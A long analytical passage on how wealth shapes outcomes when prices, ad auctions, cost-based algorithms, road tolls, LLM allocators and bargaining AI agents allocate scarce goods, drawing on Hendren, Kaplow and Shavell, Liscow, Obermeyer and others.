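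These figures come from every US income tax return for 2012, combined with other researchers' estimates of how earnings respond to tax. Hendren assumes that, for most people, earnings rise by 0.3 percent when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1 percent. The size of this response is uncertain, but the weights favour the poor whether it is strong or weak, because their direction depends more on the shape of the income distribution. Below about $43,000, a tax cut aimed at a particular income leads more people to reduce their earnings to reach it than to increase them, while above that level the reverse is true.

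Poor people get more weight because they are expensive to help through the tax system. A project that brings them $1 directly saves the government $1.15, whereas one that brings the rich $1 saves it only $0.65. Hendren's earlier draft, *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2019), expresses the same result in terms of transfers. Taking $1 from people at the top provides about $0.57 to people at the bottom, and taking $1 from the bottom provides about $1.77 at the top.

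This changes the outcome of the appointment example if A is near the top of the distribution and B is near the bottom. A would pay $995 for the appointment and B would want $609 to give it up, so moving it to A passes the ordinary test. But a tax that costs people like A $995 raises only $647, because they respond by working less, and delivering $609 to people like B costs $700, so the tax falls $53 short. B should therefore keep the appointment, and we can conclude this without judging whose gain is larger.

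Hendren's weights are much flatter than weights based on the marginal utility of money, which would count B's dollar 5 to 11 times as much as A's. Applying Hendren's weights to American growth between 1979 and 2012 still reduces the gain per household from about $18,000 to $15,000, because so much of the growth went to people with high incomes.

The weights apply to small changes and assume that taxes do not affect wages. They also share the original proof's second condition, that people with the same income gain or lose the same amount. Without it, a weighted total cannot show that everyone could come out ahead. Hendren also accepts that unless a government makes the transfers, approving the change still requires weighing one person's gain against another's.

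### The work that a weighted rule discourages

Hendren's weights seem to contradict Kaplow and Shavell, who get an unweighted total from similar premises. The explanation is that a rule favouring poor people can itself discourage work. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, criticises the short-lived 2023 version of Circular A-4 for leaving out the resulting deadweight loss, the fall in society's total resources when redistribution leads people to earn less.

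Hemel shows how an agency could estimate the tax revenue lost when a regulation discourages people from earning more. Suppose a regulation's net benefits to a person shrink by 1 cent for each extra dollar they earn, and they already pay 30 percent tax on that dollar. The share they keep falls from 70 cents to 69, or by 1.43 percent. If earnings fall by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent drop in that share, which is Hendren's figure, someone earning $100,000 will earn about $429 less, and the government will lose about $129 in tax. The agency should subtract the lost tax from the regulation's benefits, after deciding who will bear it.

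This correction can cancel Hendren's weights completely. Write s for what a small policy is worth to each person. The weighted total is Σ g·s. If s depends on what a person earns, the policy changes people's work just as a tax cut of the same size would, and costs the government Σ (g − 1)·s in revenue. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

Σ g·s − Σ (g − 1)·s = Σ s,

which is the unweighted total again. In the appointment example, suppose B had priority only because of a low income. Ending that priority would remove a penalty on earning and raise revenue by about $440. Added to the shortfall of $53, this gives about $386, which apart from rounding is $995 minus $609.

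The cancellation happens only if people would lose the benefit by earning more. Hemel's example of a benefit they would keep is a rule on the spacing of airline seats. The rule would help tall people, who earn more on average, but earning more doesn't change anyone's height. Similarly, a clinic that puts the sickest patients first helps poor people more if they are sicker on average. B would keep the same priority after a pay rise, so the extra weight on B's gain is not cancelled.

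The worst design is a sharp income limit. President Biden's 2022 plan to cancel student debt, which the Supreme Court struck down, offered $10,000 of relief to single borrowers with incomes under $125,000. As Hemel points out, earning one dollar too many would have cost a borrower $10,000. The plan used incomes from earlier years, which softened the effect, but people may expect governments to repeat such schemes. An allocator that gives priority to everyone below a fixed income also creates a sudden loss at the limit, though usually a much smaller one.

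### Whether the compensation arrives

Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, accepts most of the theory, but points out in *Is Efficiency Biased?* that the case for ignoring distribution works only if governments use taxes to offset the distributional effects of other policies. Kaplow has suggested that they might, since voters may want a certain amount of redistribution and push policy back towards it. Liscow does not claim to know how often governments do this, but finds it plausible that many effects "stick", because legislatures can be slow to act, most voters don't follow the details, and the winners may organise to keep what they have gained. Delay also reduces the value of any compensation. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar paid after ten years is worth 46 cents today.

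There is little direct evidence on whether governments offset redistribution that happens outside the tax system. When American state courts ordered more spending on schools in ways that mostly helped poorer people, Liscow found no offsetting change in taxes or other spending, even decades later. But after court orders on prison conditions, states seem to have funded the improvements by cutting cash welfare, taking from one group of poor people to help another. Because the two cases point in opposite directions, Liscow draws no firm conclusion and says that the right assumption probably depends on the institution.

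In *Redistribution For Realists*, Liscow (2022) argues that taxes are likely to redistribute too little because people judge each policy area separately. In a survey experiment, a representative group of Americans considered giving $2,000 to poor people. Support was 29 percentage points higher when recipients could spend the money only on health care, food and housing than when they could spend it on anything. An economist would expect recipients to prefer unrestricted cash, but many people think that workers deserve to keep what they earn and that nobody should go without necessities.

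Liscow estimates that the American tax code redistributes only about a ninth as much as it should under one baseline. That figure depends heavily on the baseline chosen, so it is weaker evidence than the survey. As a more concrete example, Liscow reports that US officials value travellers' time at $63 an hour at an airport and $25 on a bus. The government could build infrastructure for air passengers and tax them to give bus passengers more than $25 for each hour a bus project would have saved them, but it can also build the infrastructure without ever imposing the tax.

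Liscow would redistribute a little in many policy areas, because the waste from adjusting a rule to redistribute tends to grow faster than the amount redistributed. If the waste grows with the square of that amount, spreading the same redistribution over ten rules cuts the total waste by nine-tenths. This does not answer Kaplow and Shavell's point that redistributing through rules also discourages work, because the small penalties on earning from each rule add up.

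Weisbach (2024) objects that a norm allowing legal rules to redistribute would also allow them to favour the rich. Suppose one government uses a rule to move $10 to the poor, wasting $2, and the next uses another to move $10 back, wasting another $2. The poor have gained nothing, and society has lost $4. This is a serious worry about rules that politicians write and rewrite, but a weaker defence of the unweighted total, which already favours the rich wherever they would pay more for the same benefit.

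Monetary measures don't always favour the rich. Liscow compares a factory that pollutes a laundromat with one that pollutes people's homes. The laundromat's owner would pay $10,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss of profit, whether the owner is rich or poor. Homeowners would pay more for clean air if they were richer. So a system that allocates delivery slots among businesses can add up dollars of profit without favouring wealthier owners, but a system that allocates clean air or medical care by willingness to pay will favour wealthier people.

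### When a low price or a ration beats cash

If nobody is going to redistribute money, a designer may do better by changing the price of a good or rationing it. In a 1977 article, Weitzman compares selling a fixed supply of a good at the market price with giving everyone the same amount when incomes are unequal. He judges both methods by how close each person comes to the amount they would buy if a dollar mattered equally to everyone.

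Equal rations misallocate goods when people's needs differ, while prices do so when a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. Suppose there are 10 units of heating fuel per household, and half of the households need 12 units while the other half need 8. An equal ration gives every household 2 units too many or too few. Prices do worse than this if inequality leads rich households to buy 3 units too many and poor ones 3 too few, but better if it shifts purchases by only 1 unit. Rationing therefore suits goods that people need in similar amounts when inequality is high, and prices suit goods for which needs vary widely.

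"Redistribution through Markets", by Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, considers a planner who uses a market to redistribute money as well as to allocate goods. The planner cannot see who is poor but can learn something about this from people's choices. If sellers are poorer than buyers as a group, the best policy is to charge buyers more than sellers receive and divide the difference equally among the sellers. If inequality among the buyers or among the sellers is large enough, controlling the price and rationing can be better, even though some of the goods then go to the wrong people.

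A larger version of the appointment example shows how this can beat cash. Suppose there are 150 appointments, and 100 users like A would pay up to $995 each while 100 like B would pay up to $591. At a price of $591, every A and half of the Bs get an appointment, which fills all 150. Now suppose the system offers a choice between a certain appointment for $590 and a 50 percent chance of one for $200, which only winners pay. The Bs choose the lottery, but the As choose the certain appointment because it leaves them $405 ahead, compared with an average of $398 from the lottery.

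| | Appointments for As and Bs | Revenue | Average benefit to each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of $591 | 100 and 50 | $88,650 | $0 |
| Single price, with $19,650 shared equally among all users | 100 and 50 | $69,000 after payments | $98 |
| Choice of $590 or the lottery | 100 and 50 | $69,000 | $196 |

The last two policies cost the operator the same and allocate the same number of appointments to each group, but the lottery gives the Bs twice as much. Cash goes to everyone because the operator can't tell users apart, whereas the lottery appeals only to people who care more about the money. The lottery would fail if the Bs bid low because they hardly needed the appointment, or if people could open several accounts.

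A government that can see incomes could send the $19,650 to the Bs. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) studies price controls and similar policies alongside the best possible income tax. It finds that governments should leave goods markets alone if, among other conditions, people's tastes are unrelated to their ability to earn and do not affect how much an extra dollar matters to them. Illness violates both conditions, since it can lower a person's earnings and make money more urgent. So even a government with an ideal income tax might have reason to intervene in the market for medical appointments.

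### A service with users under several treasuries

Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes a government that can adjust income tax when it changes a rule, but a private AI service that allocates appointments across borders cannot tax anyone. Suppose A lives in one country and B in another. If the service switches to ranking by willingness to pay, A gains $995 and B loses $609. B's government may want to help B, but only A's government can tax the gain, and it owes B nothing. To complete Kaplow and Shavell's replacement, one government would have to pay the other whenever a company changed its ranking formula. Even within one country, legislators probably don't know about the formula, so they are unlikely to adjust income tax in response to it.

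This weakens the case for counting every dollar equally and leaving redistribution to taxes. The service can't use Hendren's figures instead, because they describe the cost of moving money within the United States. Hendren warns that the weights may not apply in other countries. In France, where top tax rates may be so high that cutting them would nearly pay for itself, the weight on a rich person's dollar would be even lower than in the United States. Two countries with separate treasuries have no shared tax schedule from which to calculate a weight.

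Other failed assumptions favour leaving redistribution to taxes. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that nobody leaves, but users can cancel a subscription far more easily than they can emigrate. If moving to a rival would cost A only $50 a month, the service cannot take more than $50 a month from A by favouring B. Kaplow and Shavell note a similar limit on contract law, where prices usually adjust to undo whatever a rule gives to one party.

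The company running the service also has little reason to consider the deadweight loss, because it falls on the public treasury. One service that takes back 0.2 cents of benefits for each extra dollar a user earns will hardly affect how much anyone works, but fifty such services would together take back 10 cents, on top of income tax. A designer who uses income weights should still count this loss.

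Unlike a tax office, a private service knows exactly who lost an appointment, so it can charge A $800 and pass the money to B without involving either government. In the earlier example, it could pay the 100 people who lost appointments and nobody else. This is the best answer for people who want to count dollars equally, but the service would have to make the payments and stop people from joining the queue just to be paid for leaving it. A service that can't do this could still charge less in poorer countries. That resembles a luxury tax, which Kaplow and Shavell rank below income tax but above changing the rule itself.

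Some patients should not have to choose between the money and the treatment, and for them the clinic would need a rule based on urgency. The clinic can apply such a rule without knowing anyone's income or waiting for a government to act, and a pay rise doesn't change how urgently a patient needs treatment.

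## What happens when recommenders and allocators rank by money

How much needs correcting, through taxes or otherwise, depends on how much wealth changes what automated systems choose. Wealth's effect is easy to see in the appointment example because A and B differ only in their wealth and in how much they would gain. It is harder to isolate in real cases, where the bidder may be an advertiser instead of a user, the monetary measure may be last year's medical bills, and richer people also tend to differ in health, schooling and where they live. A system can therefore favour richer people for reasons other than their money.

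### Bids, clicks and customers

Platforms that sell advertising usually rank ads by how much they expect to earn from showing each one. When advertisers pay per click, the basic formula is

score = bid per click × predicted chance of a click.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to learn the guitar. A national course company with plenty of investors' money bids $22 a click, and a community music school bids $3. A gap that wide is realistic, since *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertisers pay from $3 to $22 a click. There is also a good free tutorial, which nobody pays to promote. The other figures in the table are invented, and the points measure how much a click benefits the user.

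| | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score per 1,000 views | Points per click | Points per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course company | $22 | 1% | $220 | 1 | 10 |
| Music school | $3 | 4% | $120 | 3 | 120 |
| Free tutorial | $0 | 6% | $0 | 3 | 180 |

The company gets the space, although the school's ad would do users 12 times as much good. The school's click rate is four times the company's, but that doesn't make up for a bid one-seventh the size. The tutorial scores zero however useful it is. Under a second-price rule, which charges the winner only enough to stay ahead, the company pays $12 a click.

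An operator can reduce this effect by multiplying each score by a measure of relevance. The school would win if the operator rated it more than 1.83 times as relevant as the company. The tutorial would still score zero, so it needs space that is not allocated by bids.

The company may bid more because it earns more from each customer, perhaps by selling yearly subscriptions, rather than because it is rich. It would then bid $22 however much money it had, like the owner of Liscow's laundromat. Funding matters when a rival is short of cash. Suppose the company and the school would each make $10 from a click and clicks cost $8, but the school can spend only $300 a month. The school buys 37 clicks and then stops until the next month, while the company keeps buying. Since a click is worth the same to both, the difference comes from their wealth.

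The user's wealth has a separate effect because it changes how much the user is worth as a customer. Suppose the course costs $700 and would bring A and B the same gains as the priority appointment. A would pay up to $995 and B at most $591, so only A buys it, even though B would gain three times more from it than A. An advertiser that wants sales will therefore bid for A's attention and ignore B's.

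That may do B little harm, since B has better uses for $700. It could even help B, because an employer with a small advertising budget can reach B more cheaply than it can reach A. But poverty can make a user more valuable to advertisers. A lender that earns most of its money from late fees might expect more profit from B than from A, and would then outbid the employer for B's attention. A high bid for a user's attention shows that the bidder expects to profit from the user, which is weak evidence that the user will benefit.

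### Buying influence over the words

An ordinary ad slot shows one advertiser's message, but a language model can blend several. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction for this that runs separately for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Each advertiser supplies a language model that writes the kind of ad it wants, along with a single bid. Write pᵢ(t) for the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t, and bᵢ for the advertiser's bid. The auction then picks t with probability

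q(t) = Σ bᵢpᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ.

Each advertiser's influence equals its share of the total bids. Suppose a resort and an airline are sharing an ad for Hawaii, and the next word will be "Stay" or "Fly". The resort's model gives "Stay" a probability of 80 percent, and the airline's gives it 10 percent. If they bid equally, "Stay" appears 45 percent of the time. This rises to 62.5 percent if the resort bids three times as much as the airline, and to 73 percent if it bids nine times as much. In a demonstration with two invented advertisers, Dütting and colleagues found that the text shifted smoothly from promoting one to promoting the other as the shares changed, with a joint ad in between.

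An advertiser pays only when its bid changes the word. For each random draw, the price is the lowest bid at which the word switches to one the advertiser prefers. If the resort bids 3 cents and the airline 1 cent, the resort pays about 0.45 cents on average for the word.

Dütting and colleagues also consider averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, again weighted by bids. Under that rule, any bidder can veto a word by giving it a probability of zero, so a small advertiser keeps some power over a large one. But in one example, two advertisers who bid equally each want a certain word half the time, and it appears 56 percent of the time. A higher bid therefore does not always bring the text closer to what the bidder wants, and the second-price rule no longer works.

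Dütting and colleagues point out that methods for combining people's proposals for a public budget treat everyone equally, because no money changes hands. The auction could also give every advertiser the same weight, but that would not help the reader, who does not appear in the formula.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, bring the reader in indirectly. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, works on whole replies instead of single tokens. It starts from a reference model, which answers the user's question without regard to advertisers and gives each possible reply y a probability π(y). Each advertiser reports a reward rᵢ(y), meaning what that reply would be worth to it. MOSAIC generates a set of candidate replies and picks one at random, with chances that approach

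π(y) × e^(Σ rᵢ(y) / τ), divided by the total over all replies.

The operator chooses τ. The higher it is, the closer replies stay to the reference model and the less advertisers can change them. Suppose the reference model would give a neutral reply 90 percent of the time and a reply that recommends a brand 10 percent of the time. One advertiser values the branded reply at 3 units and the neutral reply at zero.

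| τ | Chance of the branded reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving τ, so an advertiser that valued the branded reply at 6 units would get it 98 percent of the time at a τ of 1. The payment rule makes honest reporting the best strategy. At a τ of 1, the advertiser in the example pays about 1 unit on average to raise its chance of getting the branded reply from 10 to 69 percent.

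MOSAIC and the token auction respond differently when advertisers in general have more to spend. Doubling every bid in the token auction changes neither the shares nor the text. Doubling every reward in MOSAIC moves replies further from the neutral answer, because the reference model's weight stays the same. Users would then see more commercial replies unless the operator raised τ.

Soumalias and colleagues describe the sum they maximise as social welfare because it includes both advertisers and the user. But the user counts only through how closely the reply resembles the reference model's answer, and τ sets how much weight that resemblance gets relative to advertisers' rewards. Choosing τ is another comparison between parties that a designer has to make, and an operator that earns money from advertisers has a reason to set it low.

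Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions, mostly with two invented advertisers each and 25 runs per question. In one, a user asked how to learn an instrument online. When the candidate replies came from the reference model, the answer advised practising regularly and finding a good teacher. When they came from a model that had descriptions of the advertisers, the answer recommended one advertiser's lessons and the other's learning tools. With 20 candidates from the model that had the descriptions, the results came close to what the formula prescribes.

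Neither paper tests the effect of wealth. The bids in the token auction are just numbers, and the rewards in the MOSAIC experiment came from comparing language models' probabilities, not from dollar values. MOSAIC also assumes quasi-linear utility, which is more reasonable for firms than for people. Under their formulas, though, whoever can justify a higher payment gets more of the text, whatever the reason.

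### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's own system is closer to a conventional ad auction. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model selects candidate ads based on the conversation, an auction determines which of them appear and at what price, and a separate system writes the answer. The ads appear below the answer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that advertising does not influence what ChatGPT tells people.

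Bidding has become more important since ChatGPT ads launched in February 2026. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, quotes the original rule, under which OpenAI would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat" when several advertisers competed. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced bids per click. By the autumn, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, described a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggested starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. The page does not give the weights, so an outsider cannot work out whether the music school would beat the course company.

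OpenAI has also made it easier for advertisers to pursue valuable customers. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers can have the system direct their campaigns towards clicks that are more likely to lead to a result such as a sale. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI began replacing advertisers' maximum bids with targets for their average cost. Advertisers can meet an average target while paying much more for one person's click than for another's.

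These features could make a user's wealth matter even if the system never sees an income. The system can use the current conversation and, if the user allows it, the user's wider ChatGPT history. Someone who asks about business-class flights is probably more likely to buy a $700 course than someone who asks how to delay a rent payment. But none of these sources compares the ads that richer and poorer users see, so they do not show whether this happens or how much it matters. Researchers could test it by asking for the same advice from several accounts and mentioning a different budget in each.

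Wealth more plainly affects who sees ads at all. OpenAI launched them on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a paid plan, but does not show them to subscribers to its Plus, Pro and business plans. People who can afford those plans can therefore avoid ads. But advertising helps fund a free service that B can use. OpenAI put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is only about a dollar a year per user, but for someone who cannot pay, an assistant with ads is probably much better than none.

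Ads are also becoming more like conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad talk to the business's own agent. That conversation is paid content, but the user sees it only after choosing to click. If OpenAI or a competitor sold influence over the assistant's own answer, it would need some rule like the token auction or MOSAIC, and would have to decide how much weight to give the user's interests.

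### Past spending as a stand-in for need

An allocator can also rank people by money when nobody bids. The best-known example is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. It predicted each patient's medical costs and used the prediction as a measure of need. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of the program in *Science*. They had the scores, bills and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital, so they could check how ill patients with the same score were.

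The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had about 4.8 chronic illnesses each, 26 percent more than the 3.8 for white patients. The program was good at predicting cost, as its designers intended, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. A low predicted cost could therefore mean that a patient was healthy or that a sick patient was getting too little care.

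Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health at the cut-off would raise the share of Black patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new versions of the program on the same kind of data, changing only what each version predicted. Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-scoring patients when the program predicted total costs, and 27 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The program's maker confirmed the original gap in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with costs. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent.

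This is strong evidence that the choice of target matters, but it does not isolate the effect of wealth. The study compared patients by race, and they all had insurance. Poverty could explain part of the difference in spending, because insured people may still struggle to pay their share of a bill or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by doctors could also explain part of it, and both could affect rich Black patients.

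Wealth alone would have the same effect if poorer patients skipped care because of the cost. Suppose A and B are equally ill, but A spent $6,000 on treatment last year and B, who put off several appointments, spent $2,000. A program that ranks patients by predicted spending will tend to put A first. The extra help may then add to A's bills and raise A's score again the following year.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by the software they use in patient care. The rule named race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not income, so a program that overlooked poor patients of every race equally might have complied with it. Predicting illness instead of cost helps but does not fully solve the problem either, because people who rarely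 see a doctor have fewer illnesses on record.

### Who gains from a road toll

A road toll allocates a scarce good, the faster road, to people who will pay for it. In *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy*, Gemici, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2018) study how tolls affect inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. They prove that tolls always increase inequality in a symmetric congestion game, in which everyone travels between the same two points and drivers slow each other down.

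The proof assumes that more traffic or a higher toll never lowers a road's cost to a driver, and that the same road never takes a larger share of a richer driver's income than of a poorer driver's. A richer driver could therefore always copy a poorer driver's route and lose no larger a share. So once everyone has settled on their best route, poorer drivers lose at least as large a share of their income as richer drivers do. A loss that takes a larger share from the poor raises the Gini coefficient.

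Gemici and colleagues illustrate this with Pigou's well-known two-road example, which is put here into minutes and dollars. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if all the drivers use it and 30 if half the drivers do. Without a toll, everyone takes the short road because it is never slower, so every journey takes an hour. Suppose drivers' incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $40 an hour, and they value their time at that rate. A $10 toll on the short road moves the poorer half to the long one, and the average journey falls to 45 minutes.

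| Hourly income | Road after the toll | Value of time saved | Toll paid | Net gain | Net gain if drivers share the tolls equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Long | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| $30 | Short | $15 | $10 | $5 | $10 |
| $40 | Short | $20 | $10 | $10 | $15 |

In the model, the toll leaves no driver worse off, but it increases inequality because only the richer half gains. The difference is due to wealth, since the drivers differ in nothing else.

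The result depends on ignoring how the toll revenue is used. The toll raises $5 per driver, and if the city refunds this equally, everyone gains. With small journeys, the Gini coefficient then falls by exactly as much as it would have risen without the refund. Gemici and colleagues acknowledge that spending the revenue on public transport could also reverse the increase in inequality. Their theorem is therefore a good argument against tolls whose revenue does nothing for poorer travellers, but a much weaker one against tolls in general.

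The theorem has other limits. It compares incomes before anyone travels with incomes afterwards, rather than a city with tolls and the same city without them. In the two-road example, the two comparisons give the same result because without a toll everyone loses the same share of income. But if congestion cost every driver the same number of dollars, it would increase inequality even without a toll. The theorem also requires everyone to make the same journey. If rich and poor people use separate roads and only the rich pay tolls, inequality across the whole population can fall.

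Gemici and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Singapore, which has high tolls and heavily taxes car ownership. They used data from a national experiment that recorded the movements of tens of thousands of students every 13 seconds, and estimated family wealth from property prices near each student's home. On school mornings, students in the poorest two of nine wealth brackets travelled about 7 and 5 minutes longer, respectively, than the others. The poorer students travelled about as far as the richest ones, so distance doesn't explain the difference. Richer students went by car more often, while poorer ones took the bus or walked more often.

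This is rather weak evidence about tolls, though the researchers regard it as strong support for their theorem. They did not compare journeys with and without tolls, and richer families would probably drive more in any city, especially one that makes cars so expensive. The link the data show between travel time and neighbourhood wealth could come from tolls, the price of cars, or where bus routes and schools are.

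### Language models that hand out work

A language model can also allocate things without a formula from its designer, by reading about the candidates and choosing one. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 models do this. Each model assigned questions in mathematics or general knowledge to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and the researchers treated each question as a job that benefits whichever recipient gets it. There were 63 series of 50 questions, arranged so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a series. An allocator could therefore get more correct answers by favouring the best recipients, or spread the work more evenly and get fewer.

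The researchers measured efficiency by return on investment, the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and multiplied the two for an overall score. The table shows the best and worst models beside three simple rules. (The published scores differ slightly from the product of the two averages.)

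| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and the other two rules in the table beat all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, because they accept a lot of inequality for the sake of output. That seems too generous. A consistent utilitarian would have come much closer to the last rule's return of 122, but the highest return for any model was about 69. Most of the models produced a lot of inequality and little return.

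One reason is that some models relied too much on reputation. Each allocator started with a public rating of every recipient's general ability. Low-scoring models tended to keep following these ratings, while higher-scoring models gave more weight to how recipients performed. If a model treated job applicants this way, it might favour those with prestigious degrees even after others had proved better at the work. People from rich families are more likely to have such degrees, so this could favour the rich without any reference to money.

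The models' choices were also easy to shift. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to explain each choice in a single sentence lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Prompts that promised rewards for equal treatment or threatened penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and usually lowered returns. An operator could presumably lower fairness by asking a model to favour profitable customers. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced those tested.

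The leaderboard measures how models treat recipients of different ability. It provides little evidence about wealth, because no recipient had money or could offer to pay for a task. To test for wealth, a researcher could give a model pairs of patients with the same symptoms and waiting times, change only their savings or what they offer to pay, and count how often the choice changes. Running the test once with an instruction to treat the most urgent patient, and again with an instruction to maximise the clinic's income, would help separate the model's own tendencies from the goal its operator set.

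## What happens when AI agents bargain for their users

If users A and B each have an AI agent that can negotiate, nobody has to rank them. A's agent could buy the appointment from B's, and B would receive the compensation that the Kaldor-Hicks test leaves hypothetical. Wealth can still affect the result, because richer users can offer more and may be able to buy a better negotiator.

### Coase's farmer and rancher

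In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that when a business harms its neighbours, preventing the harm also hurts the business. For example, silencing a confectioner's machinery helps the doctor next door but hurts the confectioner. Economists had previously assumed that a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move. Coase argued that the decision should depend on which harm is more serious, and that neighbours who could bargain freely would work that out themselves.

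In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the steer costs the rancher $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, so a rancher who keeps it gives up $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

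The argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that everyone knows who holds which right at the start. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe 1998) separates two claims economists have drawn from the argument. The weaker claim is that bargaining will be efficient whoever starts with the right, meaning no further deal could make everyone involved better off. The stronger claim adds that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the right. Some versions of the stronger claim also assume that wealth does not affect demand. That assumption is reasonable for businesses such as the farmer's and the rancher's, but much less so for a family that wants to sleep.

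### Prices for fumes, shortcuts and ugly buildings

Bargains among hundreds of neighbours rarely happen, because finding everyone, agreeing terms and enforcing them costs too much. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposed in 2025 that personal AI agents could do this work for almost nothing. (Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

Each agent would trade all day on its user's behalf, based on that user's preferences. A delivery truck's agent might find that a family with an asthmatic child charges more for diesel fumes, and would either pay the residents or take another street. If a woman in labour needed the quickest way to hospital, her neighbours' agents would lower their prices. Taxis could pay to cut through a neighbourhood that now bans through traffic at certain hours. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would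 have to find a price that every homeowner accepted.

One homeowner might hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that owners pool their agents. Each owner would privately enter a minimum, and the software would turn these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. But if everyone receives the same payment and everyone has to accept it, the highest minimum sets the price, so an owner who expects to name the highest still has a reason to exaggerate. Krier would also charge owners a percentage of the price they claim to discourage this.

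Krier has several answers to the worry about wealth. Agents would use willingness to pay to decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, but equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Governments or charities could provide basic agents to people on low incomes, much as courts provide public defenders, or give them vouchers to buy their own. Agents would also make it easy for poor people to act together. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and name a single price.

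Even in Krier's own examples, it is hard to tell which matters should be priced and which put to a vote. The essay lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes but settles the dispute over the ugly building by payment. Truck fumes are also hard to classify. If residents set the price, trucks will tend to use the streets where people most need money. Those residents would be better off than if the trucks paid nothing, since they could refuse the payment. But a child with asthma on a poor street would probably still breathe more diesel fumes than one on a rich street.

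### Who starts with the right to quiet

Krier accepts that wealth influences willingness to pay, and that the outcome of bargaining therefore depends on which rights each party starts with. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory just because the farmer needs cash.

Suppose a poor household would pay at most $50 a month for quiet but would want $200 to give it up. A rich neighbour values making noise at $100.

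| Who starts with the right | Most the other side would pay for it | Least the holder would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household, to quiet | $100 | $200 | Quiet |
| The neighbour, to make noise | $50 | $100 | Noise |

Whoever starts with the right keeps it. Both outcomes are efficient, since neither leaves a trade that both sides would accept. Bargaining therefore reaches an efficient outcome, as the weaker claim says, but which outcome it reaches depends on who starts with the right, which contradicts the stronger claim.

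The household's two figures are far apart because quiet matters a lot to it and it has little money. Suppose it has about $67 a month left after rent and food, and its utility is the logarithm of that sum. If quiet is worth as much to it as quadrupling its spare money, it would pay up to $50 for quiet, leaving it with $17, and would need $200 to make up for losing it, bringing its total to $267. If the neighbour has $2,000 to spare, the household loses about 27 times as much utility from the noise as the neighbour gains. A household that cared just as much about quiet but had $2,000 to spare would pay up to $1,500 for it, and would get it whoever started with the right.

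In practice, some of the gap might come from the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Krier asks whether agents should correct for such quirks or represent them faithfully, and leaves the question open. Correcting for them would not help this household, because its whole gap comes from being short of money.

A coalition would help if the noise disturbed three such households. Together they could offer up to $150 and buy quiet for a little over $100. The street would then be quiet whoever started with the right. But if the neighbour started with it, each household would spend about half its spare money on quiet it would otherwise have had for free.

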